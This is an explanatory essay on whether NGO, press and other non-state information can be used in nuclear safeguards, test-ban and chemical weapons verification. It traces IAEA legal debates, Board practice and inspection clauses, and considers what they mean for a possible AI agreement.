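# The legal standing of NGO, press and other non-state information in nuclear, test-ban and chemical weapons verification, and in a future AI agreement

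## What it means for outside information to have legal standing

Verification, in arms control, means checking whether states keep their treaty promises. Most of the information for it comes from the states themselves, which declare their materials and facilities, and from inspectors who check those declarations. People outside this process also find relevant information. A newspaper may interview an engineer who used to work at a plant, or a non-governmental organisation (NGO) may buy a satellite photograph and find a large building that no official has ever mentioned. What the law lets anyone do with such a finding depends on the treaty, and is a separate question from whether the finding is true.

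Nuclear safeguards, the ban on nuclear tests and the ban on chemical weapons all have detailed verification rules. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes that nuclear safeguards have long been considered the gold standard of the three. Governments that wanted an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same choices about outside findings and could draw on these precedents.

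### The organisations and their members

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its main legal tool is the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all of a state's peaceful nuclear material under IAEA verification. A state may also accept an Additional Protocol, which gives the Agency more information and wider access. The Agency's inspectors and analysts belong to its secretariat, the permanent staff led by a Director General.

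They investigate and report, but the Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its agreement. The Board has 35 member states, meets about five times a year and approves safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors* page. In September 2026, 12 IAEA member states could not sit on the Board because the IAEA's Statute requires Board members to belong to a regional group, and they belonged to none. *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew's history of the Board's composition, discusses this problem.

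The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) gives a recent example of the division of labour between inspectors, who supply the findings, and governments, who vote. On 1 September 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not verify the status of certain Iranian nuclear facilities because Iran had not given it access. Eight days later the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council.

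The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it is not yet in force. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names the nine: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, nevertheless operates in Vienna, and in July 2026 it had 307 certified monitoring facilities out of a planned 337, according to its *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing Treaty universalisation* (2026). It is formally still a Preparatory Commission, and the OECD NEA's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* page lists all the signatories as its members.

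The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has 193 member states, according to FDD (2021), an American policy institute, and all of them sit in the Conference of the States Parties. A 41-member Executive Council deals with doubts about compliance and supervises the Technical Secretariat, which carries out the inspections. The Council usually works by consensus, but if that fails it can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote (OPCW, *Executive Council*).

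Only states can be parties to these treaties. In the law of treaties, a party is a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. The test-ban treaty is not yet in force, so its 179 ratifying states are not strictly parties, although officials and reporters often call them that. Organisations set up by states can, however, be parties to some agreements. The IAEA is a party to every safeguards agreement, and the European Atomic Energy Community and the joint Argentine-Brazilian nuclear accounting agency have each signed one alongside their member states. No NGO, newspaper, university or company has that position.

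States have the right to vote in a governing body, to ask for an inspection of another country and to call for clarification through the treaty's own procedure. Other states can restrict these rights. The OPCW reports, for example, that its Conference asked the Executive Council to evaluate reinstating Syria's full rights under the Convention. An NGO has none of these rights. It also has no duties under the treaty, so it need not keep its findings confidential, and it does not answer to the Board or the Council if it is wrong.

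### Four overlapping labels

People who write about verification use four terms for information that comes from neither a state's own declarations nor the inspectors' work. The terms overlap because each is based on a different criterion.

*Non-state information* is defined by who produced it. It covers findings, documents, images and testimony from NGOs, the press, academics, companies or individuals, rather than from a government or a treaty body.

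*Open-source information* is whatever anyone can lawfully obtain, no matter who produced it, so a ministry's press release qualifies even though it comes from a state. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists examples such as government publications, scientific papers, trade records, news reports and satellite images, including images bought from commercial vendors. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a guide by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California for investigators of war crimes and human rights abuses, is more precise. It counts a database behind a paywall as open if any member of the public can pay for access, but excludes services sold only to police forces and answers that an investigator gets by writing to somebody privately. Under that definition, what an engineer tells a reporter is closed information until the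 reporter publishes it.

The IAEA uses the term *third-party information* for information about one state that another state, an organisation or an individual gives it voluntarily. This may include records of refused export licences, or material that a government has gathered by what the Agency calls "national means". The term depends on how the information reaches the Agency, so the same NGO report can be open-source information on the NGO's website and third-party information once the NGO has emailed it to the Agency. The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* describes third-party information as a very small part of the information the Agency has.

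The term *national technical means* classifies information by the instrument used to collect it. These instruments are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites and seismic sensors, and several treaties, including the test-ban treaty, protect their use. In American usage, the term long referred to intelligence satellites in particular. In 2019, the Federation of American Scientists noticed that the term was quietly disappearing from US military documents.

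None of these definitions settles a legal dispute. The IAEA states in the foreword to its glossary that the glossary has no legal status and should not be used to decide what a safeguards agreement means. The Berkeley Protocol was not written for arms control. The definitions do record how practitioners sort their material, but some cases soon prove hard to classify.

When a defence ministry buys a commercial satellite image, the image starts as both non-state and open-source information, because a company took it and anyone could have ordered it. If the ministry's analysts mark it up and conclude that a building in it is a missile plant, that conclusion is the government's, even though a company took the picture. If the ministry then sends the image and analysis to the IAEA, and they concern another state, they also become third-party information. It is doubtful that the image counts as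 national technical means, since the state did not own the satellite. Patton and Podvig point out that states use the same commercial sources as private citizens. States can have good reason to do so even when their own satellites have already photographed the place. *Harnessing Transparency*, a paper on missile non-proliferation, observes that governments often classify data from national means for fear of revealing too much, whereas evidence they can share in public helps to substantiate an accusation.

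Information that a state collected can also become non-state information, as when a newspaper publishes a leaked intelligence file. OHCHR treats leaked or hacked material as technically open source once it is public, but warns that the law may still restrict what an investigator does with it, and that a court may refuse classified documents even if they are already public. The government that made the file may also decline to confirm it, which leaves a treaty body with a claim that no state vouches for.

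An NGO that depends on a government grant is still an NGO, and its findings are still non-state information, so long as it chooses its own subjects and reaches its own conclusions. If a ministry commissions the finding and approves the text, the finding is really a state's case, even if it carries an NGO's name. Most funding falls somewhere between these two cases. Patton and Podvig's study had support from the Dutch and Norwegian governments, and UNIDIR is an autonomous institute inside the United Nations, so it is neither a government nor an NGO. Such funding is a reason to read the work with some care, but it does not by itself make Patton and Podvig spokesmen for either government.

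### Five questions inside one word

Lawyers normally use "standing" for a person's right to bring a case before a court. Applied to a piece of information the word is looser, and arguments about it tend to go wrong because the speakers have different things in mind. One of them means that inspectors may read an NGO's report. The other hears that the report can force a country to open its gates. It helps to split the word into five questions:

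1. Submission: who may hand the information in?
2. Use: may the verifiers consider it?
3. Demand: can it support a request for answers or for access?
4. Citation: who may invoke it formally?
5. Proof: what can it establish?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Suppose a man who lives near a nuclear plant films lorries arriving at night and emails the video to the IAEA. The Agency's definition of third-party information includes material from individuals, so he is allowed to send it. But the IAEA describes analysing such material "once validated". If nobody can establish where or when he filmed the video, the Agency may not analyse it.

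Using outside information does not give a secretariat the right to demand anything. Suppose an analyst there reads in a trade magazine that a firm has opened a new workshop. She can compare the article with the state's declarations and consider it when planning the next inspection, much as IAEA staff routinely do with satellite images. But the article alone does not oblige the state to let her into the workshop. That duty needs a separate basis in the agreement, which comes with its own conditions.

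Suppose an NGO's report on a chemical plant is strong enough that one government asks another, through the OPCW, to explain what the plant is for. The NGO could not make this request in its own name, because the Executive Council helps with consultation and clarification among states parties, and the NGO is not one. If the requesting government later loses interest, the NGO cannot pursue the request itself.

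Finally, citing information falls well short of proving it. A delegate may hold up a newspaper photograph at a Board meeting, and the other delegates may still think the paper got the date or place wrong. OHCHR warns investigators against calling information "evidence" too freely, since evidence is used to prove a fact in an investigation or hearing. The risk of deliberate fakes makes a citation even weaker as proof. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for an IAEA symposium, treats false material as a threat to open-source analysis in general, scientific literature included.

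Even a well-founded finding is subject to political judgement. Patton and Podvig argue that the same facts can lead to an accusation or a quiet consultation, depending on the politics of the moment. The vote on Iran illustrates this, even though the findings came from the IAEA itself. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the decision to report Iran lacked a legal basis. States would probably dispute an NGO's report at least as readily.

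Answering no to an early question does not settle the later ones either. Even if a treaty gives NGOs no channel for submissions, a state may still adopt an NGO's finding, which means presenting it as part of the state's own case. The state then submits the finding under its own rights and has to answer for it.

### A test case: the undeclared site

The five questions are easier to follow with one set of facts, and the facts that follow are invented.

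An NGO publishes a report on a site in a country that is party to the relevant treaty. The report contains four satellite images that the NGO bought from a commercial company. The first shows an empty plot, and the last, taken eighteen months later, shows a fenced compound with a large hall and a new power line. The report also contains customs records from a trade-data service open to any subscriber. These list eleven shipments of specialised equipment to a company with an address next to the compound. The equipment suits an activity that the treaty bans or controls, but it also has ordinary industrial uses.

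The NGO infers from all this that the country is hiding something. It cannot be sure, because it has no access to the confidential part of the country's declarations. The secretariat has access and finds no mention of the site. Nobody from the NGO has visited the site, and the NGO has no samples, measurements or witness from inside. None of the images shows what happens under the roof.

The site could be a uranium enrichment hall under nuclear safeguards, a plant for making a chemical agent under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a compound over a freshly dug shaft under the test ban, or a data centre full of restricted chips under an AI agreement.

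No government funded or helped with the work. The NGO has put the report on its website and emailed a copy to the secretariat, with the original image files and the customs data. Several newspapers have carried the story. The country has not commented. A second state, also a party to the treaty, has read the report but has not yet decided whether to act on it.

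## Whether the IAEA may use information the inspected state did not supply

Suppose the undeclared hall is in a country that has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, and the IAEA has just received the NGO's report. The secretariat's analysts may read the satellite images and customs records, compare them with the country's declarations and let them influence what the Agency does next, even though the country's government supplied none of them. No clause in the agreement expressly permits this. The permission rests on an argument about the Agency's job, which some governments and lawyers dispute, and on some 35 years of practice, which member states have often complained about but have not stopped.

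### The wording of the agreement

Every comprehensive safeguards agreement follows INFCIRC/153, a model text negotiated in 1970 and 1971 by a committee open to all IAEA member states. It does not list the sources that the Agency may or may not use, so a lawyer has to infer from paragraphs written for other purposes whether an analyst may use a newspaper article.

Paragraph 2 gives the Agency the "right and obligation to ensure that safeguards will be applied" to all source or special fissionable material (broadly, uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities. Critics rely on the paragraph's two qualifications. Safeguards apply "in accordance with the terms of the Agreement", and their "exclusive purpose" is to verify that the material does not go into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives.

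Paragraph 8 requires the state to tell the Agency about its nuclear material and the relevant features of its facilities, but the Agency "shall require only the minimum amount of information and data" that it needs for its work. This limits what the Agency may require from the state. A state might cite the word "minimum" to object to the Agency's use of trade databases, but searching them or buying a satellite photograph from a company requires nothing from the state and puts no burden on any facility. Paragraph 7 also leaves room for a wide choice of methods, since the Agency's verification is to include, "inter alia" (among other things), independent measurements and observations.

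Under paragraph 19, the Board may report a state to the Security Council at the end of an investigation if, after examining "relevant information reported to it by the Director General", it finds that the Agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons. That information need not come from the state or from inspectors, because paragraph 19 does not specify a source, whereas the clause on special inspections refers to information made available by the state. An NGO's finding can therefore reach the Board under paragraph 19, but only if the Director General thinks it relevant and includes it in a report.

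A state would have trouble getting a tribunal to hear an objection that the Board's finding rested on a press article. Paragraph 22 sends unresolved disputes about the agreement to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both sides, but it excludes disputes over the Board's findings under paragraph 19.

Under Article VIII of the IAEA's Statute, the treaty that created the Agency, each member should make available whatever information it judges would be helpful to the Agency. Most of the article concerns the exchange of scientific knowledge, and "should" is weaker than "shall". Still, the founders evidently did not expect the Agency to learn about a country only from that country. Article VIII does not mention NGOs or private individuals. It also cannot place new duties on the inspected state because, as *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) explains, the Statute's safeguards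 provisions do not bind a state until it consents to them, usually by concluding an agreement. Laura Rockwood was then a senior lawyer at the Agency and has been the main defender of the Agency's position.

### The argument for use

Supporters of using outside information argue that the Agency has to make sure safeguards cover all of a state's nuclear material, including any that the state has failed to declare. A state that hides material will leave it out of its reports, they say, so the Agency cannot rely on those reports to find it. They also argue that the Agency may use other sources because neither the agreement nor the Statute rules them out. Critics have disputed each of these points.

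### Whether the duty covers undeclared material

IAEA lawyers discuss this question in terms of "correctness and completeness". A declaration is correct if the material it lists is there in the stated amounts, and complete if it omits nothing the state was obliged to declare. Inspectors can check correctness largely by measuring the declared material. Outside information, such as a third party's satellite image, becomes valuable when they check completeness, so the Agency's right to use it depends largely on whether it has the authority to make that check.

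Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues in Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (2012), a long blog post about Iran, that the IAEA has no such authority under a comprehensive agreement alone. He argues that the words "in accordance with the terms of" the agreement refer to all its other paragraphs, which set up a system of records, reports and measurements at places the state has declared. On routine visits, inspectors may not move freely even inside those places. He concludes that the Agency's task is only to check whether declared material has gone missing. He adds that the IAEA's members created the Additional Protocol in 1997 so that inspectors could look for undeclared activity, which would have been unnecessary if the older agreements had already given them that task.

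Rockwood answered such arguments in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, which she wrote for the Arms Control Association after leaving the Agency. Her best evidence comes from the negotiations of 1970 and 1971, when one government proposed that safeguards should concern "solely" the material that a state had reported. The committee explicitly rejected this and chose the word "all" instead. She also argues that the comprehensive agreement already obliges the Agency to verify that a state's declarations are complete, but gives it few means of doing so, chiefly the special inspection. The Protocol adds broader access on a more routine basis.

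Ford (2012), in *"All" materials means all materials*, called Joyner's argument poor and easily dismissed. Joyner replied, in an exchange reprinted in New Paradigms Forum's *IAEA Legal Standards*, that his opponents had "cherry-picked phrases" from the first two articles and disregarded the rest of the treaty. Harvard's Belfer Center published a rebuttal warning that Joyner's claim might make Iran less likely to comply with its obligations. That may be true, but it does not affect what the agreement means.

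Joyner's reading is hard to reconcile with the rejected proposal, because the committee considered the very restriction he reads into the text and turned it down. Paragraph 19 also refers to material "required to be safeguarded", which is wider than material that a state has chosen to declare. His question about the Protocol has more force as a historical point. The Agency did concentrate on declared material for 20 years, and Rockwood concedes that the narrow view of its authority was the conventional one before 1991, although she calls it ill-founded. But states quite often give an organisation a task long before they give it adequate means.

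Even if Joyner is right, his argument restricts only what outside information may be about, not who may supply it. The Agency would have to ignore the undeclared hall reported by the NGO unless something connected it to declared material. But his reading would not stop the Agency from using a newspaper report that lorries had taken declared uranium out of a declared store at night, because that report concerns the task he accepts.

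### Whether the state's own reports could be enough

In 1991 the world learned that Iraq, which had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told the Board that information given to the Agency about which sites to inspect had been decisive. He said the Agency would have been a "paper tiger" if its inspectors had worked only with what Iraqi officials told them. This account comes from *IAEA Verification Activities* (Maslov and Ustinov, 2020), which is sympathetic to the critics. Maslov and Ustinov were Russian diplomats in Vienna, writing in a personal capacity.

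The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, answered that Iraq's breach should not undermine confidence in other states' compliance. Many of its members added that the companies and countries that had sold Iraq the equipment were equally to blame. These are reasonable appeals to fairness, but they do not explain how the Agency could have found the hidden sites with Iraq's reports alone.

The Agency can detect some concealment without outside help. In North Korea in the early 1990s, the secretariat itself discovered an anomaly that cast doubt on the country's first declaration. Careful measurement of declared material can sometimes show that something is missing, but finding out where it went is harder. In *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, Bytchkov and Carlson describe the working assumption behind all safeguards, which is that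 a state that breaks its agreement will leave physical and informational traces. A customs record for a shipment of specialised equipment is an informational trace, and it may sit in a commercial database that no inspector would see on a visit to a declared plant.

The Agency most needs information from other sources in countries where it does little verification. A state with little or no nuclear material may have a special protocol that suspends most of its reporting and inspection duties, so the Agency receives very little information from the state and seldom visits. For these countries, the Agency also uses other states' reports about their exports and open sources, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

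### Whether silence amounts to permission

Joyner insists that an international organisation has only the powers that states have given it, and he is right as a matter of general law. This makes it awkward to infer a permission from a treaty's silence, since a critic can argue that the states withheld any power they did not mention.

The principle has most force when an organisation wants to impose something on a state, such as sending inspectors to a new address or demanding the name of a supplier. These steps require a legal basis because the state must submit to them. Reading a scientific journal imposes nothing on anyone, and if the Agency has the duty to verify, it would be odd if it needed a separate clause before its staff could inform themselves. Some critics have proposed a middle position, in which the Agency may follow up signs of undeclared activity that it happens to come across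 but may not search for them. Rockwood replies, in her piece for the Arms Control Association, that people are unlikely to find what they do not look for.

Several objections that appear to be about the IAEA's use of outside information are really about what it then demands of the state. In March 2020 Iran told the Agency that forwarding "some papers based on the intelligence services' fabricated information" created no obligation to consider the Agency's requests. Whether or not Iran was right, it was objecting to the requests. The Group of 77's appeal to sovereignty and non-interference also concerns demands on the state, as does the provision in INFCIRC/153 that safeguards should avoid "undue interference" in a state's peaceful nuclear activities. Reading about a nuclear plant does not interfere with its operation.

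Joyner instead questions the IAEA's ability to assess the quality of intelligence. He told an Iranian news agency that the IAEA "is not itself an intelligence agency" and cannot independently judge what other states' spies give it (University of Alabama School of Law, *Professor Joyner Says IAEA Is Not Qualified To Judge Credibility Of Intelligence*). The complaint has some merit. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012), an article by a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, notes that governments degrade their photographs before handing them over, which makes them harder to authenticate. But the Agency has also rejected intelligence. In 2003 its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, concluded that material purporting to show renewed nuclear work in Iraq was not genuine. The complaint also applies less to an NGO that can give the secretariat its original image files and explain its method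 than to an intelligence service that will do neither.

The complaint can also apply to press reports. In late 2012 the Associated Press published a graph that it said came from Iranian work on a bomb. Officials of a country critical of Iran's programme had leaked the graph to the AP. It was open-source information under the definitions used earlier, but a reader at the IAEA had good reason to treat it as one government's case against another.

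### From Blix's proposals to the reforms of 1995

The members asked the Agency to verify completeness before anyone had settled what sources it might use. In September 1991 the Board and the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all IAEA members, asked Blix to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's inventory of nuclear installations and material. South Africa had just concluded its safeguards agreement.

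On 5 December 1991, Blix told the Board that the Agency should be ready to examine any information, whether it came from officials, the media or national intelligence services. He accepted that some of it would come with ulterior motives and that relying on it blindly would be a mistake, but he thought refusing to look at it would be a bigger one. He proposed a unit of two specialists, reporting directly to him, who would receive and analyse outside material and advise him on whether to use it. The Agency could begin by asking the state concerned for clarification, which he thought would not infringe its sovereignty.

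Western governments supported him. According to Maslov and Ustinov, Group of 77 members feared that the Agency would become another Interpol, relying on tips from national intelligence services and giving those services a respectable cover. The Soviet delegation, then in its last weeks, agreed that the Agency needed new tools against violators but expected serious political and technical problems.

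In February 1992 the Board agreed on a compromise, quoted by Maslov and Ustinov, which confirmed that the Agency was entitled to additional information and access to additional places, in line with its Statute and all comprehensive safeguards agreements. According to Rockwood, the Board also affirmed that these agreements extend to verifying the absence of undeclared material and activities. It did not take up Blix's proposal to call on all member states to share what they knew about violations by others, and it set no rules for receiving or processing outside material. Of the five questions, the Board had partly settled the one about use and left the one about submission almost entirely open. The secretariat did not wait for further Board decisions, and by May 1993 Blix was telling the Board that his staff had taken steps to collect and analyse the safeguards information that members supplied.

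Later that year the secretariat began Programme 93+2, a plan to overhaul safeguards within about two years. In March 1995 the chairman of the Board, reading out a summing-up of the discussion so far, said that safeguards should be designed to verify "the correctness and completeness of States' declarations". The delegate of the Philippines complained that the chairman had consulted only some delegations, and China found the endorsement of the programme's "general direction" vague. Three months later the secretariat presented its measures in two parts. Part 1 contained measures that the secretariat believed the existing agreements already allowed, including better analysis of all the information available to the Agency. Part 2 contained measures that needed new legal authority, and these became the Additional Protocol. The Board took note of the plan to carry out Part 1 and urged states to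 cooperate.

The secretariat classed the analysis of outside information as something it could do under the old agreements, and the Board let it go ahead. It is less clear than the IAEA's supporters suggest that the Board also agreed with the legal reasoning. In her 2013 book, Rockwood writes that by taking note the Board indicated its "concurrence" with the secretariat's interpretation. In a footnote to her later article, discussing other reports, she describes "taking note" as a neutral term that signals neither approval nor disapproval. The footnote seems the better guide to the phrase. But in June 1995 the Board went beyond taking note and asked states to help, which would have been strange if it had thought the measures unlawful.

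The March summing-up also has a weakness, because in it the Board expressly took no decision on the specific measures "or on their legal basis". Joyner originally claimed that the Board had never adopted the summing-up. He corrected this in Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013), after the secretariat had cited a further part of the record. He now agreed that the Board had accepted the text by consensus, but only as a statement of the "broad majority view".

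Joyner's remaining point, a serious one, is that one party to a treaty cannot decide by itself what the treaty means. A safeguards agreement is a treaty between the IAEA and one state, and the Board is part of the IAEA. Tom Coppen of Utrecht University asked him what would follow if the states had acquiesced in the Board's interpretation, and noted that even Iran cited the Board's records to support its own reading. Joyner answered that governments that treat the Board as an authority on interpretation are badly advised.

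That argument is not fully convincing, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Joyner himself applies, later practice counts towards a treaty's meaning if it establishes that the parties agree. Most states with comprehensive safeguards agreements have kept cooperating with the Agency while it evaluated outside information about them for decades. A government that had objected consistently from the start would be in a stronger position than the rest. Maslov and Ustinov, despite their many criticisms, write that nobody today directly disputes the secretariat's right to analyse third-party information. They also cite the final document of the 2010 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they describe as a consensus text. It called on parties with concerns about another state's compliance to share information with the IAEA. Joyner gives weight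 to such consensus documents because all the treaty's parties adopt them. However, the passage covers only information from governments, not from NGOs.

### The state-level concept dispute

The IAEA's use of such information grew for about 15 years with fairly little argument. *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration in the IAEA* (Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, 2009) describes a department that filtered thousands of items from open sources. Its analysts reviewed hundreds of them every day and circulated the best in an internal newsletter. They also compiled more than a hundred files on individual states each year.

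The Agency used the files to plan inspections in a new way. Before the 1990s it looked at each declared facility separately and applied much the same checks to all facilities of one type. It then began to consider a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole and to fit its inspections to them. From 2004 the secretariat called this the state-level concept. Outside information was bound to matter more under this concept, because the Agency could not assess a whole country from the accounts of its declared facilities alone.

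In 2012 Russia openly challenged the concept. Rockwood found this surprising, since Russia is a nuclear-weapon state with no comprehensive agreement and had supported the earlier reforms. The secretariat had been using the phrase "information-driven safeguards", and Russian diplomats began calling them "intelligence-driven". Hibbs traces some of their distrust to two episodes in which intelligence about Iran had embarrassed or surprised Moscow. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, told the Board that Western countries wanted such safeguards to enter "the national security domain" of developing countries.

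Other states raised more practical concerns at the General Conference of September 2012. They asked what counted as safeguards-relevant information, whether the secretariat would start making political judgements about countries, and why it was acting without the approval of the Board or the Conference. The Conference asked for a report, and Director General Yukiya Amano issued one of 11 pages in August 2013, but it did not satisfy the sceptics. The secretariat then held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014, and in August Amano issued a supplementary document of about 60 pages, GOV/2014/41.

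### What GOV/2014/41 commits the secretariat to

The document asked the Board to take note of its clarifications. It creates no new rights or obligations for states or the Agency, as Amano stressed, and it changes no existing interpretation. It is useful because paragraphs 132 to 153 give a detailed public account of how the secretariat treats outside information, and member states can hold the secretariat to that account.

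The IAEA sorts the information it uses into three classes: what the state itself supplies, what the Agency gathers through its own activities such as inspections and laboratory analysis, and "other relevant information", which covers open sources and third parties. The first two classes make up the great majority. States with comprehensive or voluntary agreements submit about 700,000 accounting entries a year. By comparison, the Agency had contracts with about 20 suppliers of commercial satellite images and received around 150 reports a year of refused purchases of nuclear-related goods.

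A report that an NGO sends to the IAEA counts as third-party information, but the document mentions organisations and individuals only in brackets, as examples, and the kinds of material it goes on to describe mostly come from governments. The information must also be "relating to another State", which makes sense if the sender is a government but is puzzling if the sender is an individual, such as an engineer reporting on her own country. There is no sign that the secretariat would reject her information for that reason.

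Staff with the right expertise validate all information by checking its accuracy, quality and internal consistency. The document gives the example of a published article about experiments in uranium conversion, a step in making reactor fuel. An analyst asks whether the source is credible, such as a reputable journal, whether the reported results contain technical flaws, and whether the work matters for safeguards, as it would if the experiments used nuclear material. If the article is irrelevant, the secretariat takes no further action. If it is relevant, the secretariat decides whether to follow it up, perhaps with a letter to the state or a visit where the agreement allows one. In the case of the undeclared hall, an analyst asking the same questions would check the dates of the four images, trace the company in the customs records and ask what else the equipment could be for.

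A group of specialists responsible for the country then weighs the material against everything else the Agency knows about that country, and several layers of review follow. The secretariat promises not to act on any information "without thorough analysis", and it admits that some third-party information has proved not to be credible. Amano repeated the promise in October 2018, after Israel's prime minister had accused the Agency of failing to act on Israeli intelligence about Iran. The International Crisis Group quotes him as saying that the Agency "does not take any information at face value".

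Validation is getting harder as both the analysis and the faking of information become automated. Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024), at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, report that the IAEA uses AI to analyse open-source information, including satellite images and publications, when it checks whether states' declarations are complete. They list AI-generated fakes among the risks.

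If third-party information raises a concern, the secretariat always takes it up first with the state in question, as Blix had suggested in 1991. This protects states against accusations that an exchange of letters could have resolved, and the document reports that in most cases the Agency can complete its assessment and resolve the concern. However, it also alerts a state with something to hide early on that somebody has noticed. The NGO will probably learn nothing. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 bars the Agency from passing on what it obtains in implementing an agreement to any outside organisation or person, so it can hardly tell the NGO what the state replied.

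### Russia's condition

Russia still wanted a firmer limit. It proposed that the secretariat take third-party information into account in planning inspections, and especially in drawing conclusions, only if the secretariat is ready to defend that information in an open discussion with member states. Maslov and Ustinov present this as insurance against fabricated evidence and complain that Western governments dismissed it as micromanagement. Christopher Ford, by then a US assistant secretary of state, accused Russia of trying to undermine the Agency's ability to evaluate all available information.

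The proposal would go too far as a condition for planning, though it has benefits that its opponents tend to overlook. A state accused on the basis of a document should have some chance to see it and answer it, and the Board can judge a finding better if it knows its basis. But analysts follow many leads that come to nothing, and having to be ready to defend each one before the member states would discourage them from following any. The proposal would also expose sources. A government that shared an intelligence file with the Agency might never share another, and an engineer who had written in confidence could go to prison.

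Such a rule would do little to restrict the use of published non-state information. The secretariat could show every delegation the NGO's images and customs records without exposing a confidential source, because they are already on the NGO's website. The rule would mostly restrict the use of intelligence and private tips. Russia may have wanted to make the Agency less dependent on Western intelligence services, but its rule would also have made the Agency relatively more dependent on think tanks and newspapers, many of which are Western too.

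The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), published jointly with a Moscow research centre, reports discussions in which American, Russian and other experts, including Rockwood and Hibbs, looked for common ground. The participants noted that the Agency may use national and open-source information to plan its activities but must base its conclusions on its own safeguards work. This is close to the commitment already made in GOV/2014/41, although Maslov and Ustinov maintain that the conclusions on Syria and Iran rested mostly on third-party information. Some participants also suggested a standard protocol for receiving outside material. That would matter more to NGOs and private individuals than to governments, which can already contact the Agency through their permanent missions in Vienna.

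## When an outside report obliges a state to answer the IAEA or open a site

The IAEA secretariat may ask a state about an undeclared hall described in an NGO's report. The state has to answer only if a clause of its agreement covers the question, and has to open the building only if a further clause applies. None of these clauses mentions the press or NGOs, but an outside report can reveal a gap in the state's declarations, which the state may then have a duty to explain.

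| Step | Who decides | What the state owes |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification (INFCIRC/153, paragraph 69; Additional Protocol, Article 2.c) | The secretariat | An answer about something it has already reported, normally within 30 days |
| Special inspection (paragraphs 73 and 77) | The Agency asks; if the state disagrees, the Board or arbitrators take up the dispute | Immediate consultation, and access if it agrees or loses the dispute |
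| Urgent action (paragraph 18) | The Board, on a report from the Director General | The action the Board calls for, without delay (some lawyers deny that this binds) |
| Complementary access (Protocol, Articles 4 and 5) | The secretariat | Access, usually at 24 hours' notice, or every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency another way |

### Questions about what the state has declared

Under paragraph 69 a state must, at the Agency's request, amplify or clarify "any report" it has made, where relevant to safeguards. The 30-day limit comes from the model for the Subsidiary Arrangements, the technical annex to each agreement. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) reproduces that model. Article 2.c of the Protocol applies the same duty to a much longer list of declarations, including those on research that uses no nuclear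 material, the manufacture of certain equipment and the state's nuclear plans for the next ten years.

Both clauses cover only information that the state has already given. A country that has never mentioned the hall may reply that there is no report to clarify. But its inventory is supposed to list all its nuclear material, so asking whether there is uranium in the hall amounts to asking whether the inventory is complete. That argument is weaker for a workshop that makes centrifuge parts and holds no uranium, because a comprehensive agreement does not require the state to report such a place, although the Protocol does.

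### Special inspections and the Board's urgent powers

If the answers do not settle the matter, the Agency can ask for a special inspection. Paragraph 73 allows this if the Agency "considers" that the information made available by the state, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, is not adequate for the Agency to do its job. The inadequacy must be in the state's information, but the Agency will often notice it only by comparing that information with something else, such as the inspectors' own measurements or a satellite image showing a hall that the state has not declared. The paragraph leaves the judgement to the Agency and sets no standard of proof for whatever prompted the doubt.

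Inspectors do not get access automatically, because paragraph 77 requires the IAEA and the state to consult "forthwith" and provides for access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the state can ask the Board to consider the question, and either side can take the dispute to arbitration. Under paragraph 18, the Board may decide that action by the state is "essential and urgent" and call on it to act, even during arbitration.

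Joyner argues in Arms Control Law's *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?* that a state may lawfully refuse a special inspection. In his view, to "call upon" a state in international law is to exhort it, so refusing is not non-compliance. He was answering several specialists who had called special inspections legally binding. He is right about the first stage, because the Agency's request alone does not oblige the state to give access.

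He is less convincing about what follows. Under the IAEA model text, a dispute goes to the Board and then to arbitration, not to arbitration and then the International Court of Justice, as he describes it. The Court's president only appoints an arbitrator when one is missing. The arbitrators' decision is binding, so a state that lost would have to admit the inspectors. Paragraph 18 also uses the words "the required action", and letting the Board act during arbitration would serve little purpose if it could only make a plea. The phrase "call upon" can also impose an obligation. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the Court treated a Security Council paragraph beginning "Calls upon all States" as binding.

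Whether a state is legally obliged to answer or open a site may not matter very much if it is considering refusal. A finding under paragraph 19 does not require a breach, so the Board could still report a state that had a legal right to refuse every visit.

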